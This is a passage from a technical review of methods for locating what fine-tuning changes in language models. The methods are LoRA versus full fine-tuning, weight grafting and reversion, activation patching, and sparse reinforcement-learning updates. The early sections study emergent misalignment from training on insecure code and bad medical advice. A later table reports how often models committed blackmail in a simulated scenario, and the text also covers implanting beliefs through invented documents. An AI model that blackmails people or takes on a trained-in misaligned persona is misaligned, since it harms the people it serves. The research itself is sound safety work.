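Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B models on Betley and colleagues' insecure code using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the same prompts and starting weights. In the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.06%. Three more training runs of each kind gave the same pattern.

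Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which doesn't count as misaligned, so full fine-tuning might appear safer only because it leaves fewer answers in prose. Drake and Eberstadt checked this by asking the coding version of the model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers after full fine-tuning from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

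The learning rates are another possible problem, but probably a smaller one than they seem. The adapters trained at half the rate of full fine-tuning, when Thinking Machines would recommend ten times the rate. However, Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r, which multiplies the adapter's output by 64/√32, or about 11. The adapted weights would therefore have started changing at more than half the speed that the tenfold rule implies. Full fine-tuning also produced little misalignment (at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers) at the other rates they tried, from half to two and a half times the original, or with up to three passes through the data.

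They also defined a persona direction as the average hidden state on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They then computed its cosine with the average shift in hidden states that fine-tuning caused on a fixed set of texts. The next table combines these cosines with results for LoRA at four ranks.

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Cosine with persona direction |
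|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | positive |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 1.6% or less | −0.10 |

(Rank 32 gives 5.1% here and 3.4% in the main comparison, which is some indication of how much these rates vary.)

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a solution specific to writing insecure code, so training amplifies an existing persona that writes such code. With more capacity, they argue, the model learns the narrow solution without relying on the persona. If they are right, the adapter is a bad ablation of full fine-tuning in this case. Tightening the restriction produced a different result rather than a weaker version of the full one, and the smallest adapter, which is the easiest to interpret, was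 the least like full fine-tuning.

The change of sign is less informative than it appears, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the hidden states against the persona direction, by nearly as much (an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, against −0.073 for insecure code). The negative sign therefore seems to come from full fine-tuning on code in general. Only the positive movement under LoRA was specific to insecure code, since LoRA on secure code gave a cosine near zero. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models. The cosines are also small, since a cosine of 0.17 means that about 3% of the squared length of the shift lies along the persona direction, and −0.10 means 1%.

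### How far the rank result extends

The fall with rank may not be due to rank alone. Dividing α by r is meant to make adapters of every rank learn at about the same speed at first. If α were fixed and divided by √r instead, a rank-64 adapter would start by changing the weights about eight times as fast as a rank-1 adapter. The higher-rank models may therefore have had more effective training as well as more capacity. A rank-64 adapter might also use only a few strong directions. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) reports that an adapter's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, is often much lower than its nominal rank.

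An earlier experiment found a different pattern. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B at 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. Misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50, and then fell, though some remained at the highest ranks. Cundy had predicted a peak at intermediate ranks from much the same theory, reasoning that very small adapters can't learn anything new while very large ones can learn the task directly. The theory has now been used to explain peaks both near rank 50 and at rank 1, and it would be more convincing if it predicted the peak's location in advance. Cundy's data are also noisy, with only about 2% of answers misaligned overall and two of the eight questions accounting for most of the effect.

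The effect of rank also depended on model size. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank experiment with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. All of their models belong to one family, so it isn't known whether a 32-billion-parameter model from a different family would show the same contrast.

The choice of training data matters even more. Under full fine-tuning, bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice, so full fine-tuning doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Risky financial advice gave 13.9% and advice on extreme sports 6.4%. This order doesn't match how openly harmful the data are, since independent ratings put the sports advice highest and the medical advice only third of the four. Drake and Eberstadt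 suggest that the rate of misalignment depends on how close the solution to the training task lies to the broadly misaligned one. They have no direct measure of that distance, so for now their explanation mostly restates the results.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower training loss than the narrow one, which would explain why training tends to find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning run towards other solutions by varying its learning schedule, but they found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Changing the training method did produce such a run in the insecure-code case, though with a different model and dataset.

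### Looking for the adapter's solution inside the full update

Even if full fine-tuning builds its own solution for insecure code, its update could still contain the adapter's solution among other changes. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by decomposing the full update and keeping only its R strongest singular directions. If the adapter's solution were there, some small R should have brought the misalignment back. Misalignment rose slightly, but it rose equally when they truncated the secure-code update, so the test was inconclusive. For bad medical advice, misalignment rose steadily as they restored more directions, nearly reaching the rate under the full update, while the good-advice control stayed low. The update behind that misalignment is spread over many directions, so a rank-1 adapter would be a poor guide to it.

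Drake and Eberstadt also checked whether full fine-tuning avoids the persona only because its update is large. They added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, which at its strongest eliminated the insecure code. Misalignment rose from 0.12% without the penalty (one answer in 800) to 1.12% with the strongest penalty (nine in 800). They treat both rates as background noise, which is a fair reading with a single run per setting, but the results don't rule out a small effect. Even 1.12% is well below the rate the low-rank adapters produced.

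Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with bad medical advice give the most direct evidence of what a restriction during training can do. In the finished 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction from the hidden states in one band of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction had no such effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they pushed the hidden states away from the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning. Average misalignment over three runs rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while pushing in random directions left it the same or lowered it. Their explanation is that training adjusted the weights to counteract the push and overshot. The models differ in size and the interventions aren't identical, but the contrast resembles the earlier one between reverting parameters and freezing them. Compensating for the push may even have made the smaller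 model depend more on the direction the restriction was meant to exclude.

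## Transplanting fine-tuned weights into the original model

Freezing layers or using low-rank adapters can change the solution that training reaches, so neither method directly shows which parts of an ordinary full update account for its effects. Grafting and reversion avoid this problem because they use the update from a finished run. But they create a mixed model that no training run produced, and some of its successes and failures come from the mixing.

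### How a graft works

A graft needs two checkpoints with the same architecture and a shared origin, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter chooses a mask, copies the fine-tuned values it selects into the original model, and tests the result without further training. For example, if three pretrained weights are (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), their fine-tuned values are (1.1, 0.5, 0.4), and the mask is (0, 0, 1), the grafted weights are (1.0, 0.5, 0.4).

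The result depends heavily on the mask, which determines which fine-tuned weights are transplanted. The mask can select part of the architecture, such as all the feed-forward blocks, or the parameters that changed most during fine-tuning. An optimiser can also search for the entries that work best, which trains the mask without training the weights any further.

### Learning the mask

Panigrahi and colleagues used an optimiser in 2023 to find very small grafts in RoBERTa-base. They began with a mask m₀ that selected the 0.001% of parameters that had moved furthest during fine-tuning. They then gave every parameter a trainable number s and defined the mask as

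m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(s)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(s)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start σ(s) is close to 0, so m equals m₀. Raising s for a parameter removes it from the mask if it was in m₀ and adds it if it wasn't. They trained s for 100 steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task.

The final masks covered at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500), and the grafts kept at least 95% of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy. The share of the accuracy gain they kept can be lower, because the pretrained model already does better than zero. The table gives results for four tasks with 4,096 training examples per class. A random graft of the same size stands in for the pretrained model, since copying a random 0.01% of the update should change very little.

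| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned graft | Random graft | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 101% |
| Topics of news stories | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 94% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 91% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 88% |

Recovery is still high, but the random grafts don't rule out the most serious objection, which is that the mask may have learned the task. Suppose that fine-tuning changed four weights by +1, −1, +1 and −1, and that a score shifts by the sum of these changes. The full update leaves the score where it was, while a mask that keeps only the positive changes raises it by 2. An optimiser can therefore find a mask that produces an effect the full update doesn't have. A mask for RoBERTa has plenty of capacity for this. Choosing 8,500 parameters out of 85 million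 can encode about 125,000 bits, while Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter learned its task with only 208 bits.

The random masks weren't optimised, so they don't test this. A better control would optimise a mask in the same way on an update that can't contain the skill, such as the real update with its entries shuffled within each weight matrix, or an update from fine-tuning on randomly reassigned labels. If masks of the same size then recovered nearly as much, the original recovery would be mostly due to the search.

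One of Panigrahi and colleagues' results counts against the strongest version of the objection, that the search can make a solution out of whatever update it is given. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, instead of plain gradient descent, the same kind of search found no good sparse graft. The result also narrows the main finding, since most fine-tuning uses AdamW. Sparse grafts reappeared when they added a penalty on the total movement of the parameters, and when they trained one model on eight tasks together.

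The grafted models gave the same label as the fully fine-tuned ones on 86% to 97% of test examples, depending on the task, but were much less overconfident. On tasks with two sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13.2 points to 3.6. The graft for judging whether a sentence answers a question also transferred better to judging whether one sentence contradicts another. On one such dataset it scored 80.1, compared with 62.1 for the fully fine-tuned model. Training only the same 8,500 parameters from their pretrained values gave a score of 66.4 on that dataset, but did better than the graft on the original task (87.4 against 84.7). Panigrahi and colleagues take the better transfer as a sign that the graft isolates the core of the skill. It may also be that a smaller change to the model does less damage to what it could do before.

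### Swapping weights word by word

An ordinary graft uses the same mixture of original and fine-tuned weights for every token. Nief and colleagues vary the mixture from token to token to find where in a sentence the model uses what it learned in fine-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on invented film facts. For each dataset, they generated 1,000 records, each containing a title, two actors, a genre, a city and other details, and turned each record into five short articles and five question-and-answer examples. One dataset paired real actors with fake films, another used fake actors, and a third shuffled the casts of real films. In the main test, the model receives an unfinished sentence such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and passes if the right co-star is among its five most likely next tokens.

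A language model processes this sentence from left to right, so the experimenter can load the fine-tuned weights for "Brad Pitt", switch back to the pretrained weights for "starred in a movie", and load the fine-tuned ones again for "with". At each position, the model uses the weights loaded at that point to compute and store the keys and values that later positions attend to. A graft at the actor's name can therefore affect the computation at every later position.

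Using fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token gave nearly the same accuracy as the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost zero accuracy, about the same as the pretrained model. The results were similar in all three datasets, so it made little difference whether the facts concerned invented actors or contradicted real casts.

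Nief and colleagues infer two routes to the fact. In "enrichment", the model adds information about the co-star to its hidden state while it reads the actor's name, and the pretrained weights can pass this on to the prediction. In "recall", the last token retrieves the co-star from a hidden state that contains only the name. Sometimes one route alone was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment and kept much of its accuracy when every position but the last used fine-tuned weights. The other three models scored close to zero in that condition.

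In the main test, the last token is also the preposition that introduces the co-star, so recall might be tied to the preposition rather than to the final position. Nief and colleagues checked this with a question prompt ending in "An actor named" and found that the last token still mattered.

To find out which parts of the layers perform the recall, they used the fact that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually doesn't learn that B starred with A. They trained one model on facts in a single order and another on both orders, then tested the order that only the second model had seen. Both models had learned the same sentence patterns, so they differed mostly in the facts they had learned. Copying the attention output matrix and the feed-forward blocks at the last token worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights there. In Gemma and Llama, copying these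 parts in the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect. When the receiving model was the original pretrained one, however, recall also needed attention weights trained on the sentence patterns at the actor's name.

Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that blocking attention damages factual recall more than blocking the feed-forward layers. The two results are compatible, because blocking a component removes everything it does, while replacing its weights removes only what fine-tuning added.

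Swapping the output head did not change the overall pattern, but the fine-tuned head raised accuracy when the model used fine-tuned weights only on the tokens of the actor's name. Those tokens may therefore carry information that the original head decodes less well.

The criterion is generous, because it counts a prediction as correct if the right name is among the five most likely tokens. Nief and colleagues print five randomly chosen predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the last token only. Four count as correct, but the right name ranked first in only one. In another, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right name, Uta, 0.8%, which ranked fifth. Under a stricter criterion, the overall pattern stayed the same but the individual routes became weaker. They also became weaker under gentler fine-tuning that mixed in ordinary text, and when Nief and colleagues trained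 Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. The evidence that the two positions are enough together is therefore stronger than the evidence that either can be enough alone.

### Why patching activations answers a different question

Activation patching is older and more common than transplanting weights. A researcher runs two models, or one model on two inputs, saves a hidden vector from one run, and pastes it into the other. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues used it across models to study how fine-tuning improves entity tracking, such as remembering which box contains the apple. They found that Llama 7B and its fine-tuned descendants mainly used the same circuit. By pasting activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, they traced the improvement to better handling of information about the correct item's position.

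Pasting a component's fine-tuned output into the original model shows where in the computation the improved information appears, but not which weights improved it. In the notation used for inherited change, primes mark the fine-tuned model, and a component of the original model computes F(h). Grafting the component's fine-tuned weights gives F′(h), while pasting in its fine-tuned output gives F′(h′), which includes the effects of everything that changed earlier in the network.

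In the two-parameter model, pasting b's fine-tuned output into the pretrained model recovers 100% of the effect, while grafting b's fine-tuned weight recovers only 41%, because the pasted output also reflects a's update.

Pasting a whole hidden state has the same problem, and it also overwrites whatever the receiving model had computed up to that point, including information that later layers might use. After the paste, all further computation uses the receiving model's weights. Nief and colleagues asked whether the model can retrieve the co-star at the last token from a hidden state that hasn't been enriched. Testing this requires changing the weights that act on the hidden state while leaving the state itself alone.

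Dahiya and Blondin did both kinds of transplant with the same attention head, copying either its weights or its output from the end of pretraining into an early checkpoint. The table shows how far each transplant moved the score towards the right name.

| Transplant | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the mature head | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Output of another head of similar size | +0.01 | −0.35 |
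| Weights of the mature head | +1.60 | +2.58 |
| Weights of eight other heads, chosen at random | −0.21 | +0.41 |

Both transplants had effects that their controls lacked. Copying the weights had about three times the effect of pasting the output, the reverse of the two-parameter model's result, so neither method gives an upper limit for the other. Dahiya and Blondin ran the experiments separately and don't explain the difference. Perhaps the transplanted weights produce output that suits the early model because they work from its own hidden states, whereas the pasted output reflects hidden states that model never had.

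The transplanted weights did more than strengthen the head's output, since multiplying the early head's own output by 16 only raised the score from −0.75 to −0.54. In the 410M model, copying this head alone closed 68% of the gap between the checkpoints, and also copying eight heads that promote the right name raised this to 88%.

### Resetting layers

Researchers have also reverted weights outside fine-tuning. In 2019, Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained networks from scratch, then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Many layers could be reset with almost no loss of accuracy, while resetting a few critical ones ruined the network. Giving a layer fresh random values did far more damage than restoring its original ones, even though both sets came from the same distribution. The trained layers still depended on the particular random values they had started with, which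 correspond to the pretrained values in fine-tuning.

A layer may have learned something useful during fine-tuning even if resetting it to its original weights doesn't reduce performance. Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example. They copied layers 13 to 18 in each direction between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraMedical, an existing fine-tune of it, and tested the results on 1,273 medical exam questions.

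| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruct model | 63.2% |
| Instruct model with six medical layers | 69.6% |
| Medical model with six instruct layers | 73.8% |
| Medical model | 73.0% |

Grafting the six layers recovers 66% of the medical training's gain, yet reverting them loses none of that gain. The formula for interactions gives about −74 percentage points between these layers and the rest of the update, close to the case where either set alone is enough. A researcher who ran only the reversion would have dismissed these layers, while one who ran only the graft would probably have concluded that they were the main store of medical knowledge.

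### Layers from a reasoning model

Most of Lee and colleagues' transplants are between two models derived from the same base model, rather than between a base model and one derived from it. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model and two models derived from it, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason. They identified the block of neighbouring layers whose internal similarities had changed most between the base and reasoning models, which made up 15% to 35% of the layers. They then copied that block from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one.

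Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on 87 problems from the MATH benchmark, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of the AIME competition. The main control was a graft of the same number of layers from elsewhere in the reasoning model. The chosen block beat the average of these grafts in all 18 combinations of model and test, and grafts that didn't overlap with it lowered accuracy on average. Models given the chosen block still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere.

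Lee and colleagues had used the same 87 problems to choose the block, so they also tested on 413 others. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1 point in the sixth. The gains are modest and come from a single run, but they make it unlikely that overfitting to the 87 problems explains the whole effect.

What the graft does to the receiving model is less simple than adding reasoning. If m selects the copied layers, the new parameters are

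θ = θ(base) + m ⊙ Δ(reasoning) + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ(instruct)

Copying in the reasoning layers therefore also removes the instruction tuning in the layers they replace. Some of the gain could come from this removal, since Ahuja and Blevins improved a model by reverting some of its middle layers. Resetting the same layers to their base values instead would separate the two effects.

The grafted models generally wrote longer solutions, as reasoning models do. Forcing the ungrafted models to keep writing reproduced the gains in only some cases. The three grafted Ministral models also improved on competition problems that neither the donor nor the original host could solve.

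### Moving an update to a later checkpoint

Researchers can also graft a complete update onto a different checkpoint from the one that produced it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use this as a shortcut. Safety researchers often want to give a model a particular belief or value by training it on invented documents, such as news articles that describe a fictitious world. Ideally they would do this before the model learns to act as an assistant, but then they would have to repeat that later training, called post-training, for each experiment. Most therefore train the finished assistant directly. Nutter and colleagues train the base model on the documents and add the resulting update to the finished assistant:

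θ = θ(post-trained) + Δ(documents)

As a side effect, direct training led the models to treat unrelated made-up things as real. The average probability Qwen3-14B gave to something being real was 87 points higher for real things than for made-up ones before direct training, 31 points higher after it, and 70 points higher with the graft. Direct training also made the models' preferences between pairs of items less consistent, and the graft reduced this damage too.

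A weaker intervention would do less harm, and the graft sometimes produced less of the intended behaviour, especially in Llama 3.3 70B. To account for this, Nutter and colleagues ran a separate experiment on false facts, comparing the graft with an earlier checkpoint of the directly trained model, chosen because it held the false beliefs about as strongly. The gap between real and made-up things was 80.5 points for the graft and 60.3 for direct training, so the graft's advantage isn't just due to a weaker effect.

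The advantage depends on the training stage at which the update was learned. In the OLMo 3 32B family, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, an update learned before post-training worked on every later checkpoint with little damage. Updates learned at any later stage, including those that Nutter and colleagues moved from one post-trained checkpoint to another, damaged the final model much more.

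It is less clear that the graft predicts what the full procedure would have done. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on documents about an AI that values animal welfare, and then post-trained it. On their 100-point scale for the intended behaviour, this model scored 46 and a control without the documents scored 29. The graft scored 72, which overstated the documents' effect by a factor of about two and a half. On grade-school maths, the graft scored 65% and the model it was supposed to approximate scored 92%, though direct training reduced the score to 3%.

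The difference is even larger in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about an AI constitution. The table gives the share of runs in which the model committed blackmail in a simulated scenario that gave it the opportunity.

| Model | Before post-training | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 37% | 45% |
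| Trained on constitution, then post-trained | 0% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Control with grafted update | – | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Nutter and colleagues present this as a benefit, because grafting restores an improvement that post-training had mostly erased. That may be right for someone who wants a safer model. But the graft poorly predicted what constitutional documents achieve in a normal training pipeline, because it leaves out the interaction between the documents and the training that follows them, which largely determined the result here.

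### A model that no training run produced

The main problem with all these methods is that they separate layers that were trained together and combine them with layers from another model. A transplant can fail because the transplanted parameters lack the ability being tested, or because they receive input in a form they can't use. Even when it works, the receiving model may be supplying much of what seems to come from the transplanted parameters.

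A graft that does nothing at normal strength is only weak evidence that the update lacks the behaviour being tested. In Nutter and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, training the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice made 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they trained the base model on the same conversations and grafted its update onto the instruction-tuned model, only 0.13% were misaligned. Multiplying the update by 3 before adding it raised this to 15.8%, with 87% of the answers still coherent. The original update was not too small, since on similar financial data the base model's adapter was slightly larger than the instruct model's. They attribute the failure at normal strength to the mismatch between the weights the adapter was trained with and the weights it was added to.

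Lee and colleagues' results with OLMo 3 7B suggest that the mismatch can grow as training continues. They copied layers 8 to 14 into the base model from eight successive stages of reasoning training. The gain on the 87 MATH problems reached 14.6 points with layers from step 20,000, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with layers from the last two stages. The gains varied a lot between runs, but the late drop appeared in every run. The donor was still improving on competition problems late in training. The copied layers may have become better suited to the donor's other layers and worse suited to the base model's.

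Successful grafts can be misleading too. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a small 28-layer model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. One fine-tuned version followed the name on 75.0% of test questions where the description contradicted it. A second version, trained with scrambled names, did so on 14.4%. Copying the second version's lower 14 layers into the first produced 66% of the drop between the two rates, copying the upper 14 produced 65%, and copying the output layers produced none.

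These shares add up to 131%, so they can't measure how much of the improvement each half contains. When Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second pair of models, the lower half gave 21% and the upper half 45%, a total of only 66%. The halves' effects overlapped in the first pair, while in the second some of the improvement required both halves together, although the architecture was the same and the training recipes were nearly identical.

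Khan and colleagues also had independent evidence about where the model reads the names. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 (counting from 0) removed most of the shortcut in the first model, but blocking it in the first eight layers had almost no effect. All four critical layers are in the upper half, yet replacing only the lower half removed two thirds of the shortcut, presumably because this changed the input to the upper layers. They therefore describe their grafts as a decomposition of what they copied, not as a localisation of the fix.

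Mixed models can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability under test. Some of Nief and colleagues' grafted models put most of their probability on punctuation or common tokens such as "the". The researchers suspect that when only some of the hidden states contain the new fact, the model's predictions become uncertain and default to frequent words. If so, a low score on film facts would partly reflect a general disturbance. Measuring the grafted model's loss on ordinary text would help show the size of that disturbance.

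## Where weights and representations change most, and where it matters

Grafting or reverting each part of a model in turn takes many tests, and the resulting mixed models are hard to interpret. Researchers often instead attribute the effects of fine-tuning to the parts that changed most, or to the parts that the fine-tuned model relies on most. This shortcut mixes up three quantities: how much a layer's parameters changed, how much its hidden representations changed, and how much the model's behaviour depends on the layer. A layer with frozen weights can produce very different outputs after fine-tuning because it inherits changes from earlier layers. The model's dependence on a layer can also differ from how much that layer's parameters or representations changed.

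### Edge attribution patching

Li and colleagues compared the second quantity with the third. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task. They then used edge attribution patching (Syed et al., 2024) to find out what the fine-tuned models relied on.

An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one, for instance from an attention head in layer 3 to the feed-forward block in layer 7. One could measure an edge's importance by corrupting what it carries and running the model again, but even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from u to v, the score is

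score(u → v) = | average over inputs x of ∇M(x) · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

Here M measures the model's preference for the right answer, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to v's input. x′ is a corrupted copy of x, and a(x) − a(x′) is the change at v's input when u runs on x′ instead of x. Suppose that corrupting u changes v's input from (3, 1) to (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0), and that the gradient there is (0.5, 2). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, so the model's preference should fall by about 1.

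This linear approximation can be wrong for large corruptions. The score also averages over inputs before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

Li and colleagues corrupted inputs by masking the sentiment words, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence, depending on the task. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task. With only those edges, the model retained at least 90% of its performance. Feeding corrupted information through those edges instead reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges therefore matter more than random ones, although corrupting random edges also reduced performance substantially.

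### The layers that change and the layers that matter

To measure change, they compared each attention head's pattern before and after fine-tuning using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and averaged the results over the heads in each layer. They also computed CKA between the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. On a scale from 0 (everything in one layer) to 1 (an even spread), the distribution of importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, while changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most often didn't contain the most important edges. Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated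 with its causal relevance.

That is probably right as a warning, but the evidence for it is weak. They give no correlation coefficient, so the conclusion rests on comparing plots. The importance scores also include feed-forward blocks, while the KL divergence covers only attention, so a layer could be important because of its feed-forward block even if its attention patterns hardly change. The last layers also inherit the changes from all the earlier ones, so one would expect the largest representational change there even if every layer's update were equally large.

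### A component's importance and its update's importance

A more basic limitation is that edge attribution patching scores components by their importance in the fine-tuned model, not by how much fine-tuning changed them. A component can be vital to a task even if fine-tuning left its weights unchanged.

The two-parameter model f(x) = a·b·x shows the difference between setting a parameter to zero and reverting it to its value before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only b, the parameters end at a = 1 and b = 2. Setting a to zero then reduces the output to zero, so a is essential to the output, but reverting a has no effect because it never changed. If fine-tuning changes both parameters, each ends at 1.414. At x = 1, setting a to zero then lowers the output from 2 to 0, while reverting a to 1 lowers it from 2 to 1.414.

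Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained low-rank adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then intervened on the output of one block at a time and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%, with nearly the same split on four quite different datasets. The feed-forward blocks had no adapters, so their weights had not changed. They also carried much of the effect in a separate test that replaced a block's output with the output it gave when the adapters were off. These blocks respond to the output of the adapted attention layers, so the 58.4% does not show where learning took place.

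The same kind of approximation can be aimed at the update. For any score and any set of parameters S, the effect of reverting S is roughly

score(θ₁) − score(θ₁ − m ⊙ Δ) ≈ Σ Δᵢ · ∂score/∂θᵢ

where the sum runs over the parameters in S and the derivatives are those of the fine-tuned model. In the two-parameter model, with the output as the score, this gives 0.414 × 1.414 = 0.586 for a, which is exactly what reverting a costs. The training loss would be a bad choice of score. Its gradient is close to zero at the end of training, so the estimate would be near zero for every parameter, however much damage reverting it does.

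### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

The first quantity, how far the parameters moved, has attracted most attention in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, though training could have changed any of them. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

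The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of entries changed in nearly every weight matrix, but the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank, with average ranks above 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. Sparse and low-rank are different properties. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 update that changes only the diagonal affects 0.02% of the entries but has full rank. A rank-1 adapter usually changes every entry.

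Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. One used DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other used PRIME, which rewards a model's own solutions to maths problems. Training only the remaining weights gave slightly higher average scores than full training (41.9 against 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME). After this training, 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME were within 0.00001 of their values after full training, and all were within 0.0001.

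Those percentages overstate how closely the runs agree, because unchanged weights match almost by definition. In the public DPO and PRIME models, 81.4% and 77.0% of weights were unchanged. If the repeated runs left similar shares unchanged, about 60% to 70% of the weights that did change ended up at the same values, which is still a close match for two training runs.

The subnetworks also overlapped between runs. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59% of one subnetwork and 33% of the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model contains a partly reusable structure that reinforcement learning acts on.

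### How 16-bit rounding hides small updates

Later work attributes much of this to rounding. Models usually compute with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger weights. A small update can leave a weight closest to its old 16-bit value, so the rounded weight does not change.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a weight w has to move by about |w|/256 before its stored 16-bit value changes. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 0.0004. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical of reinforcement learning, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the change would take roughly 130 steps in the same direction. The exact number is lower. Between 0.0625 and 0.125,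 16-bit values are 0.00049 apart, and a weight that starts on one of them has to move half that distance, which takes 82 steps.

The next table gives the exact numbers for four weights at that learning rate and at 0.00002, which Li and colleagues used for most of their supervised fine-tuning.

| Weight | Change needed | Steps at 0.000003 | Steps at 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 2 | 1 |
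| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 82 | 13 |
| 1 (moving up) | 0.0039 | 1,303 | 196 |

These counts assume every step moves a weight in the same direction. If the signs are random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, as in Luo and colleagues' account of slow forgetting, and a weight of 0.1 would typically need about 6,600 steps at the lower rate. The last row may also explain why the normalisation layers seem not to change. Their gains are usually much larger than ordinary weights, so the same number of steps is less likely to change them detectably.

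Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. In the five models they examined, between 95% and 98% of the weights were too large for a typical single step to change their 16-bit values.

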